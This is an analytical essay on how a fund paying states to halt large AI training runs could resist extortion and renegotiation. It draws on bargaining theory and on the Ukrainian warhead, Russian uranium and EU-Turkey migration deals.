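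More donors make a restart more likely if each acts alone. Suppose that ten governments would each lose $20 billion from a restart, and any one of them could pay the state not to restart. Each would hope that another would pay, and by Harstad's formula the state's rate of restarting would roughly triple, from 3% to 9% a quarter. Harstad considers this arrangement unstable and expects one government to end up paying for everything, whereas a joint fund would at least divide the cost.

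### Whether a binding schedule cures the delay

In Harstad's model, agreement is delayed because the buyer is free to stay away. If he had to negotiate, the two sides would agree at once. A fund that has signed a three-year schedule and put the money in escrow can no longer choose to wait, so the schedule prevents the delay for as long as it runs.

A promise to sign by a certain date would be much weaker. Suppose everyone expects the fund to sign today or else wait another 18 quarters. A $12 billion payment after that wait is worth about $8.3 billion now, slightly less than the $8.4 billion from a restart. The state would therefore restart at once if the fund missed the date, which should make the fund sign. But if the fund did miss it, both sides would gain by agreeing to meet again next quarter. The fund expects this, so it can miss the date safely. Harstad shows that such fixed dates fail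 whenever the parties can renegotiate. Escrow is better because the fund cannot persuade a third party to give the money back.

The delay can return when the schedule ends, because the fund may wait a few months to see whether the state will keep restraining itself without payment. Harstad's model of renting, in which the buyer pays for conservation for a limited time, has the same weakness, and longer contracts reduce it because they expire less often. This is a good reason to prefer one six-year agreement to two three-year ones, and another reason to renew early.

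Escrow guarantees the agreed price, but it does not stop a recipient state from threatening to resume training to get a higher one.

Removing the state's ability to restart would stop the threat, but that ability also protects the state against cuts in its payments. In *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), the political scientist William Spaniel argues that concessions can persuade a country not to build nuclear weapons, and that they can last because the country would build if they were withdrawn. Suppose weapons would cost a country $5 billion to build and let it extract $1 billion a quarter in benefits from its rival. With the same 2% discount each quarter, building is worth $45 billion, so the country would be equally happy with $900 million a quarter and no weapons. The rival saves $100 million a quarter by paying. If it later cut the payment to $500 million, the country would start building.

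Spaniel's rival keeps paying because it expects the other country to build if the concessions stop. Harstad's buyer keeps delaying payment because it expects the owner to wait. The owner usually does, since the buyer may pay next time. A recipient of AI payments would be in a similar position to Harstad's owner unless it had another remedy for late payment, such as interest or a reserve that the escrow holder could release. With such a remedy, it would have less need to threaten to resume training.

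### Holding out for a later deal

Some states may refuse to sign at all because they expect better terms later. In Bas and Coe's theory of deals to stop nuclear programmes, set out in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), the parties are most likely to reach a deal early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will turn down an early deal and continue its programme.

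The same reasoning could apply to the $12 billion offer, which is worth $3.6 billion to the state after costs. Suppose the state thinks there is a 50% chance that a frightened fund will offer $20 billion in two years. That offer would be worth $11.6 billion after costs, or about $4.9 billion today once the state allows for the delay and the chance that no offer comes. Since that is more than $3.6 billion, the state does better to refuse the $12 billion and keep training.

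A fund could try to prevent this by announcing that its offers will only get worse. The announcement would be hard to believe, because the fund would have more reason to stop a state that is two years closer to a dangerous model. It would be more practical to set a cut-off date, as the Multilateral Fund did, and pay no compensation for chips added after it. The state could still hold out for more money, but it could not increase its claim by adding chips.

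Bas and Coe also find that sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal, while a late one depends on the threat of immediate conflict. They found support for their predictions in the historical record, but the sample is small because only a few dozen countries have ever explored nuclear weapons. An AI fund could hardly threaten a nuclear power with immediate conflict, so its late deals might be generous but unenforceable.

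*Leveraging Latency* (2023), by the political scientist Tristan Volpe, gives another reason for a state to settle early. Volpe studied how countries such as Japan, North Korea and Iran used nuclear technology to bargain with the United States. As a country's programme advances, its threat to build a bomb becomes more believable, but its promise to stop becomes less believable because the programme is harder to reverse and the country has to do more to prove its good faith. Beyond a certain point, further progress therefore reduces the country's bargaining power.

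The two accounts seem to conflict, since Bas and Coe expect better offers late in a programme. They may be compatible if the threat of conflict replaces the trust that an advanced programme has lost. That threat would not be credible against China or the United States, so Volpe's argument should apply more strongly to them. A government with huge clusters and a half-trained model might find that no fund believed it would stop, whatever it was paid. It could regain some trust by handing over chips, and the fund should pay well for that.

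### Whether inspections help an extortionist

Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, found that inspections did not make extortion easier in a bargaining game, even though a resumption threat works better when the fund can see that the state is able to restart. They compared two versions of the game, in which a powerful country faces a weaker one that may or may not want nuclear weapons for their own sake. The weaker country decides whether to arm. The powerful one can then attack, offer money for disarmament, or do nothing. In one version it can see whether the weaker country has armed, and in the other it has to guess.

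A government had a better chance of being paid under inspections than if it kept others guessing and worried. In every situation where secrecy gave it some chance of a payment, inspections made the payment certain, and in some other situations only inspections gave it any chance. Inspections made the payer more willing to offer money because they reduced its risk of paying a country to disarm when it had never armed.

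This is encouraging for a fund that wants to combine payments with inspections, but the guaranteed payments have a serious drawback. Suppose weapons would be worth $12 billion to a country that really wanted them and would do the powerful country $40 billion of harm. The powerful country thinks there is a 50% chance that it faces such a country, and an attack would cost it $30 billion. Paying $12 billion is cheaper than either attacking or accepting an average loss of $20 billion. But the powerful country pays only countries that have armed, so the weaker country arms to collect the money, even if it doesn't want to keep the weapons.

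An AI fund could make the same mistake by paying only states with large training programmes. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would cost about $300 million at 2025 prices, so a government could build one, offer to stop using it, and recover its money with the first quarterly payment. The cut-off date would prevent this if it fell before anyone announced the fund. Paying every state that refrains from training would also remove the incentive to build a cluster, but most of the money would go to countries that were never going to train anything.

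Benson and Wen's result does not settle whether a recipient could make repeated threats, because in their game a country that accepts the money gives up its weapons for good and the game ends. A state that has only paused training can repeat its demand the next year.

### Terms that leave less to renegotiate

A price formula can deal with fair requests before they turn into threats. In the example, the agreement could pay $300 million a quarter plus $700 million multiplied by an index of open-market rents for AI chips. The payment would rise to $1.7 billion without negotiation if rents doubled, and fall to $650 million if they halved. The formula should leave out chips that the state buys after the cut-off date.

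The donors would have to accept an uncertain bill. If rents doubled after the first year, they would owe another $5.6 billion over the remaining eight quarters, so they would need a reserve and probably a cap on the total. Market rents also leave out military power, so the formula would be of little use to a state whose restraint mainly weakens its army. The fund should not try to put a price on that loss, because it could never check the figure.

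The donors could also hand the payments to a trustee with no authority to change the price. A government that demanded $2 billion would have nobody at the trustee to bargain with, but it could still go to the donors, who could set up a second account. The donors might slow themselves down by requiring their parliaments to approve any increase, with a six-month wait before it took effect. This should discourage a bluffing state, since it would lose money by restarting training in the meantime. But if the donors believed that a restart would be catastrophic, they would probably find a way around their own rules. A trustee without discretion would also have to turn down fair requests, so the arrangement needs a formula for adjusting the payments.

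Paying for steps that a state cannot easily reverse weakens the threat more directly. Harstad compares buying a forest with renting its conservation. Under a rental, the owner can still cut the trees later. Buying the forest removes that risk, but the buyer then has to protect it. Harstad therefore expects countries to buy conservation at home, where protection is cheap, and rent it abroad. Unlike forests, chips can be moved, so a fund could buy 100,000 H100s for about $3 billion and store them somewhere safe. By Harstad's reasoning, the fund should prefer this to paying indefinitely for the chips to stay unused.

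However, a forest takes decades to regrow, whereas a state can replace its chips as soon as someone will sell it more, so buying them works only if new supply is also controlled. A state that has given up its chips also can't respond to a missed payment by restarting training, and in Spaniel's account that threat is what makes the payer keep paying. The state could reasonably insist on full payment when it hands over the chips.

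The threat of sanctions makes a restart less attractive, but it can also make the fund less likely to sign if it comes too early. In Harstad's model, a timber boycott makes the owner less tempted to cut, so the buyer feels less pressure to pay. In the example, sanctions that lowered the value of a restart from $8.4 billion to $6 billion would cut the chance of the fund ever signing from 63% to 42%. A fund that has already signed and deposited its money cannot respond to sanctions by waiting, so the donors should commit the money before they threaten sanctions. They should threaten them only for a restart, not for asking for more money, because a state may have a fair claim to more.

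### A restart that gains value every year

The comparison with forests is most misleading about how the incentive to break the agreement changes over time. The timber in a forest may be worth about the same next year, but the value of restarting training could grow quickly while an AI agreement is in force. If the state's lost business started at $700 million a quarter and doubled every year, its costs over three years would be $19.6 billion. The fixed $12 billion, or $4 billion a year, would leave it $1.2 billion ahead in the first year and $7.2 billion behind in the third. An owner who cuts down a forest also cannot sell its conservation again, whereas a state that restarts training can stop and ask for a new price, although it will keep any model it has finished.

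Kennard and colleagues consider two countries that bargain twice, where one will have a better alternative to a deal the second time. If this shift in bargaining power is moderate, side payments can keep the peace. The country gaining strength compensates the other in advance for the better terms it will be able to demand later. A recipient of AI payments could do this by accepting less than $1 billion a quarter at first, or by paying a deposit. If the shift is larger, the country gaining strength cannot afford enough compensation, and the two settle on a worse policy. If the shift is large enough, no peaceful agreement is possible.

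Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, but AI development could restart something like a hundred times faster after a pause, which does not usually happen with a nuclear programme. Plan A would have companies in several countries scale up slowly, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan holds back software improvements while the world keeps building chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. A restart would therefore proceed 25 times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster in 2040, when a year's progress at the 2030 pace could take less than a day.

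### Plan A's measures against a restart

The AI Futures Project expected this problem and proposed making the new chips easy to destroy. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains that the United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centres against the other. If the deal broke down, each would destroy its own chips as it left so the other could not take them. Both would then fall back on an agreed stock of computing power in "cold storage", large enough to roughly restore the balance before the deal. As Forethought describes it, the chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running.

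If these measures worked, two of the premises behind a resumption threat would no longer hold. A state could not restart training quickly at full scale, and it would lose a large part of its economy by trying. That loss would be a stronger deterrent than any payment from a fund.

Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the destruction. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own too. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy, because otherwise the United States could rebuild. China could instead keep everything and race. The destruction would not help it win, because its computing power would fall from roughly half of the American total to about a tenth, since the cold-storage stocks reflect the balance before the deal.

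The power to destroy also creates a new opportunity for extortion. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, points out that a country could use this power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A government whose economy relied less on chips might threaten to trigger the destruction because its rival would suffer more. The critique also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before that stage. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, replied that countries would have to handle disputes case by case, that this would still be a big improvement on the present, and that he would welcome a better procedure. The objection about extortion seems right to me where money is concerned, because a country that can cripple its rival's economy has a stronger threat than one that can only restart its own training.

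The plan does not claim that its measures make the deal safe. The co-author cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. A fund that promises payments over the same decade should therefore keep most of its money recoverable.

Forethought leans towards limiting the chips instead and letting capabilities grow slowly through better software. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly suggested that heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power might gain 15 to 30 years on their own in many cases. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that the resulting systems may be harder to monitor. But a fixed stock of chips would help a fund that pays for restraint, because the value of restarting training would grow much more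 slowly and the recipient would have less reason to renegotiate the price.

A middle-sized state could accept a milder version of Plan A's approach. It could place any new chips in a neutral country, use them for permitted work, and agree that the host would switch them off if the state restarted forbidden training at home. The state would then lose the income from those chips as well as its remaining payments, and enforcement would not require bombing. The host would need to be a country that the state could not easily pressure. It should switch off the chips only if the inspectors find a violation, so that the donors could not threaten a shutdown to force the price down.

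## States that threatened to resume what they were paid to stop

Ukraine was paid to give up nuclear warheads, Russia to give up weapons uranium, and Turkey to hold back refugees. Each at some point stopped cooperating, or said that it might, while asking for more. They differed greatly in how quickly they could go back on the deal.

### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads and some 2,500 shorter-range tactical ones remained in Ukraine. Only Russia and the United States had more. Ukraine had already declared that it wanted no nuclear weapons, and it agreed to send the tactical warheads to Russia by July 1992.

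In March 1992, after about half of Ukraine's tactical nuclear warheads had gone to Russia, President Leonid Kravchuk halted the transfers because he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling them. The US secretary of state hinted that American aid was at risk. Within a month Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling, and by early May the remaining warheads had left. Ukraine had won monitoring but no money, according to *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), a history by a former US ambassador to Ukraine.

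Ukraine bargained much harder over the long-range warheads. The government wanted security guarantees, payment for the warheads' highly enriched uranium, and help with the cost of destroying the missiles. Parliament went further and claimed ownership of the weapons in July 1993, by 226 votes to 15. In November it approved an arms treaty on the understanding that Ukraine would give up only 42% of the warheads.

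Ukraine's threat to keep its nuclear warheads was largely a bluff. Soon after independence, senior missile officers had told officials that the warheads would last 10 to 15 years at most and that Ukraine had no test site. Maintaining a nuclear force would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. The government accepted that it should give the weapons up, but it never published the review, possibly because doing so would have weakened its bargaining position. Pifer suspects that Washington's fixation on the warheads made some Ukrainians value them more as a bargaining chip. An AI fund that discussed only a state's largest cluster could have the same effect on how that state values the cluster.

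The offers grew as the talks went on. The United States had refused to pay for dismantling until parliament ratified the treaty, but in June 1993 it agreed to start once Ukraine began removing warheads from missiles. In January 1994 it promised at least $175 million, and by March it was planning $700 million, including economic aid. Russia had offered reactor fuel only for the uranium in the long-range warheads. In February 1994 it also agreed to write off $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt for the tactical warheads, which Ukraine had handed over two years earlier without compensation.

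Some of Ukraine's demands were a fair claim rather than extortion. American officials believed Ukraine had a right to the value of the uranium, which they put at about $1 billion, according to Deseret News' *3-way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament*. But Russia promised the debt relief only in a private letter, because it feared other former Soviet republics would ask for the same.

#### Fuel for warheads

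The *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), which Kravchuk signed with Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin, matched payments to deliveries. Within ten months, Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the exchange and would deduct it from later payments for Russian uranium. Ukrainian and Russian officials then agreed on monthly schedules for the remaining deliveries.

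Neither side had to trust the other for long, because Ukraine would lose the next shipment of fuel if it stopped the trains, and Russia would not get the next warheads if it withheld the fuel. The first 60 warheads left in March 1994, and the exchange continued with only brief delays until May 1996, when a dispute over debt relief threatened to stop the final transfers. The debt relief was for tactical warheads that had left four years earlier, so Ukraine's only leverage was the few long-range warheads it still had. The two governments settled the dispute, and the last trains left on 31 May, a day before the deadline.

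After that, Ukraine could no longer threaten to keep the weapons, and building new ones would have taken years and more money than it had. American aid continued, but mostly to support economic and political reform and to destroy the empty missile silos.

The loss of leverage later hurt Ukraine. Russia, the United States and Britain had also promised to respect its borders, and Russia broke that promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. Ageing warheads probably would not have protected Ukraine for so long. But Ukraine received the fuel while it still had warheads to withhold, and it had to rely on the promise long after it had none. A state that sells its chips should put little value on anything the buyer promises to do after the chips are handed over.

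### Uranium from Russian weapons

In February 1993 Russia agreed to take 500 tons of highly enriched uranium from its weapons, dilute it into reactor fuel and sell it to the United States over 20 years. The parties expected Russia to earn about $12 billion. Once American power plants had burned the fuel, nobody could turn it back into a weapon. But Russia could stop the next shipment at any time, and did so repeatedly.

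The American buyer was USEC, a government company that became private in 1998. It paid within 60 days of each delivery, but only for about two-thirds of what Russia sent, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (GAO 2000), a report by Congress's auditors. Power companies pay separately for natural uranium and for enriching it, and USEC paid Russia only for the enrichment. Russia was supposed to get the rest of its money by selling an equivalent amount of natural uranium, but American mining companies had obtained trade restrictions that kept most of it off the market. *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie 2004), an account by a State Department adviser, values a full year's deliveries at about $450 million for enrichment and $250 million for natural uranium.

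Russia halted uranium deliveries for much of 1997, and again from late 1998 into early 1999. According to the US nuclear regulator, NRC (1999), the dispute came up at a summit between Clinton and Yeltsin in September 1998. The next month Congress provided $325 million to buy the natural uranium from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries. It would release the money only if Russia signed long-term contracts to sell the rest, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia signed with three Western companies in March 1999, and deliveries resumed.

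Russia was asking for payment for goods it had already delivered, so the $325 million settled a debt and did not raise the price. Russian law also barred the export of state assets without a contract for payment, which made the halt closer to a warning than to a bluff. Other governments could still conclude that the threat worked, because American officials had been looking for a way to pay since the mid-1990s and Congress found the money only after Russia stopped shipping.

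In May 2000 Russia stopped deliveries again, to protect its payments rather than to demand more. A Swiss company with a claim against Russia was trying to seize the payments in American courts. Clinton issued an order protecting them, and Russia soon resumed deliveries. An AI fund's payments would need similar protection from the recipient's creditors.

#### A threat that failed

In 1999, after market prices had fallen, USEC also made a threat, saying that it might resign as the government's agent unless it received $200 million. The government began interviewing replacements, and USEC dropped the request, conceding that it would lose more by leaving. The government could refuse because other companies could have done USEC's job, though a change would have been disruptive, but it could not have bought Russia's weapons uranium from any other country.

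The paying side also made demands. Nuclear Engineering International reported that USEC wanted a 15% price cut when the pricing agreement expired at the end of 2001. The two sides kept the old price for 2002 and then adopted a formula that averaged published market prices over three years. They also agreed to adjust the formula if necessary so that Russia would earn at least $7.5 billion from enrichment by 2013. The formula gave both sides less to argue about, and an index of chip rents might do the same in an AI agreement.

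The last shipment reached Baltimore in December 2013. Russia had earned about $17 billion in all, according to The Moscow Times' *Uranium Shipment Signals End of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Deal* (2013). Russia refused to extend the deal. It was richer by then, uranium was cheap, and President Vladimir Putin disliked anything that resembled a handout.

The deal permanently removed enough material for about 20,000 warheads, but it did not limit Russia's arsenal. Russia sold only what it considered surplus. *Looking Back*, by Pavlov and Rybachenkov, cites Western estimates that Russia would still have about 700 tons of the material. A fund that buys chips could have the same problem if a state sells its oldest 100,000 and keeps its best.

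### Turkey's border

More than a million people reached Greece by sea during the migration crisis of 2015 and 2016, most of them crossing from Turkey. The European Union had already set aside €3 billion for refugees in Turkey when the two sides met on 7 March 2016. Turkey offered to take back everyone who crossed irregularly to the Greek islands. It also asked for more money, according to the EU Delegation to Bosnia and Herzegovina.

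The EU's promise became firmer as the talks ended. In a draft of 16 March, published by Statewatch (2016), the EU was ready to consider up to €3 billion more if the commitments achieved their "desired results". In the European Council's final version, *EU-Turkey statement, 18 March 2016* (2016), the EU promised the additional €3 billion provided that the commitments were met. Turkey could now earn the money by meeting its commitments, even if migrants kept coming. The total had doubled to €6 billion before the deal took effect.

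Irregular arrivals fell by 97%, according to Synergia Foundation's *Breaching the Fortress*. The EU set up the second €3 billion in March 2018, but it paid for projects run by outside organisations rather than giving money directly to the Turkish treasury. EU auditors later found that the projects met real needs but were running late, as The Brussels Times' *There could have been more value for money in EU's aid* reported. This made the money a weak incentive, because the Turkish government could complain that it had not received what the EU had promised, and the EU could not easily punish the government without cutting off schools and clinics for refugees.

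Turkey's President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had threatened for years to "open the gates". On the night of 27 February 2020, after Syrian government forces had killed 33 Turkish soldiers, Turkey stopped guarding its borders with the EU. Within hours, people were heading for Greece in boats and buses, according to CSIS's *Seeking a Path to Europe, Refugees and Migrants Ultimately Turned Back*. Turkey wanted more money, as well as support for its military operations in Syria, according to *Crisis not averted* (Jones, Kilpatrick and Pallarés Pla, 2020). The demand for military support was unrelated to the migration deal, much as Hungary's vetoes over Ukraine had nothing to do with its courts.

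Greek police and soldiers drove thousands of people back with tear gas, water cannon and stun grenades. The Migration Policy Institute notes reports that some asylum seekers were beaten, robbed and stripped. Erdoğan discussed a new deal with European leaders on 17 March, and Turkey was guarding the border again before the end of the month. By then the Covid-19 pandemic was also restricting travel.

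Erdoğan did not get the support he wanted in Syria, and many Europeans accused him of blackmail. But Bianet reported that some EU ambassadors conceded the EU would have to pay more. In 2021 the EU planned another €3 billion for refugees in Turkey, to cover the years up to 2023. That was about €1 billion a year, down from €1.5 billion a year if the original €6 billion covered 2016 to 2019. The threat may have helped to secure the money, although the EU would have had good reason to pay anyway, because Turkey was still hosting more than 3.5 million Syrians.

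The restraint has mostly lasted, though Turkey can still open the border at any time. The European Commission (2024) counted 39,619 irregular arrivals from Turkey in the first ten months of 2023, 15% more than a year earlier but a small fraction of the number in 2015.

### How common such threats are

The political scientist Kelly Greenhill made the most systematic count of attempts to use migration as pressure. She found at least 56 between 1951 and 2006, of which nearly three-quarters succeeded at least partly, according to Hemispheres' *Book Review* (2026). She combined a broad survey with detailed studies of some cases, and counted a case as at least a partial success if the target met some of the demands. Fidel Castro, for example, used a wave of Cubans arriving in Florida to get an agreement on prosecuting hijackers and eventually a new immigration accord, according to Tufts Journal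 (2008).

The success rate is high, but it is weak evidence of what an AI fund should expect. A government that won one of its five demands would count as a partial success. The cases also cover many kinds of pressure, most of it by governments that nobody was paying for restraint.

Missing cases are a more serious problem. Suppose governments make 100 threats and 40 succeed. If researchers hear about 90% of the successes but only 25% of the failures, they will record 36 successes and 15 failures and conclude that 71% of threats work. Greenhill acknowledges in *Interview with Kelly Greenhill* that evidence can be hard to find and that it may take time to establish what happened.

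The error could also go the other way. A payer that gives in has reason to keep quiet, as Russia did over the debt relief, so some of the most successful threats may never become public. Governments presumably threaten when they expect to win, so even a complete record of threats would overstate what a typical recipient could get.

Counting threats doesn't show how many governments could have made one and didn't. To find that out, researchers would have to start with every state in a similar position. The Soviet breakup provides a very small sample of such states, because it left long-range missiles in three countries besides Russia. Kazakhstan had 104 missiles that could carry up to ten warheads each, and Belarus had 81 with one each. Both reached agreement with Russia fairly quickly, though Kazakhstan followed Ukraine's position for a few months in early 1992. Only Ukraine held out for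 long, and its case is by far the best known.

One state in three is too small a sample to give a rate, but it helps correct the impression left by a list of famous threats, because hardly anyone writes about the countries that took the Multilateral Fund's money for ozone projects and did the work. The well-known cases show that a recipient can sometimes get more by threatening to stop cooperating, but not that most recipients would try.

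States that make no threats may also benefit from concessions made in response to another state's threat. The 1994 statement, for example, promised compensation for uranium to Kazakhstan and Belarus as well as Ukraine.

### Buying the capacity or renting the restraint

Ukraine and Russia gave up material that they could not get back, whereas Turkey agreed only to keep guarding a border. A training limit could take either form, depending on what happens to the chips:

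| Deal | What the recipient gave up | Time needed to reverse it | What happened to the price | Threat that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's warheads | The weapons themselves | Years | Rose during the talks | None after the last shipment |
| Russia's uranium | 500 tons of material | Impossible for fuel already burned | Arrears paid, then a market formula | None over what it sold, but it kept a large stock |
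| Turkey's border | The option of letting people leave | Hours | Doubled before signing, then fell per year | The same as before |
| Training limit, chips in place | Large training runs | Days | Unknown | Lasts as long as the chips work |
| Training limit, chips removed | The chips themselves | As long as it takes to get new ones | Unknown | Depends on control of new chips |

Other agreements that paid governments for restraint but left them able to reverse course have ended badly. North Korea kept its reactor, Kenya kept its power over farming and Ecuador kept its oil field, and all three eventually did what they had agreed to stop or forgo.

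This comparison probably makes buying a capacity look better than it is. Ukraine's government had privately decided that the warheads weren't worth keeping, and Russia thought it had more uranium than it needed. Governments may sell a capacity mainly when they no longer value it much, and take payments for not using it when they still do. North Korea might have refused any price for its reactor.

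If the chips stay in place, a training limit most resembles the deal with Turkey, but the payer would find a restart harder to handle. Greek police could hold the border for weeks while politicians talked, though this did great harm to the people they drove back. Nobody could hold back a training run that way. Turkey could also undo most of the effect by guarding the border again, whereas a state that stopped after finishing a run would still have the model. However, a fund can buy the chips, an option the EU did not have with Turkey's border.

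As in the exchange of fuel for warheads, a state with 100,000 H100s could ship them out in batches and receive payment for each batch as it arrived. How quickly this weakened the threat would depend on how large a training run the fund feared. Shipping 90% of the chips would lengthen a run of 10^27 FLOP from about four months to more than three years. But a run at the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would go from three hours to only 28. With a cap that low, the state would keep most of its leverage until the last few batches, as Ukraine did in May 1996. The fund should therefore save a large share of the money for the final delivery and put it in escrow, so that the state has no reason to hold those chips back.
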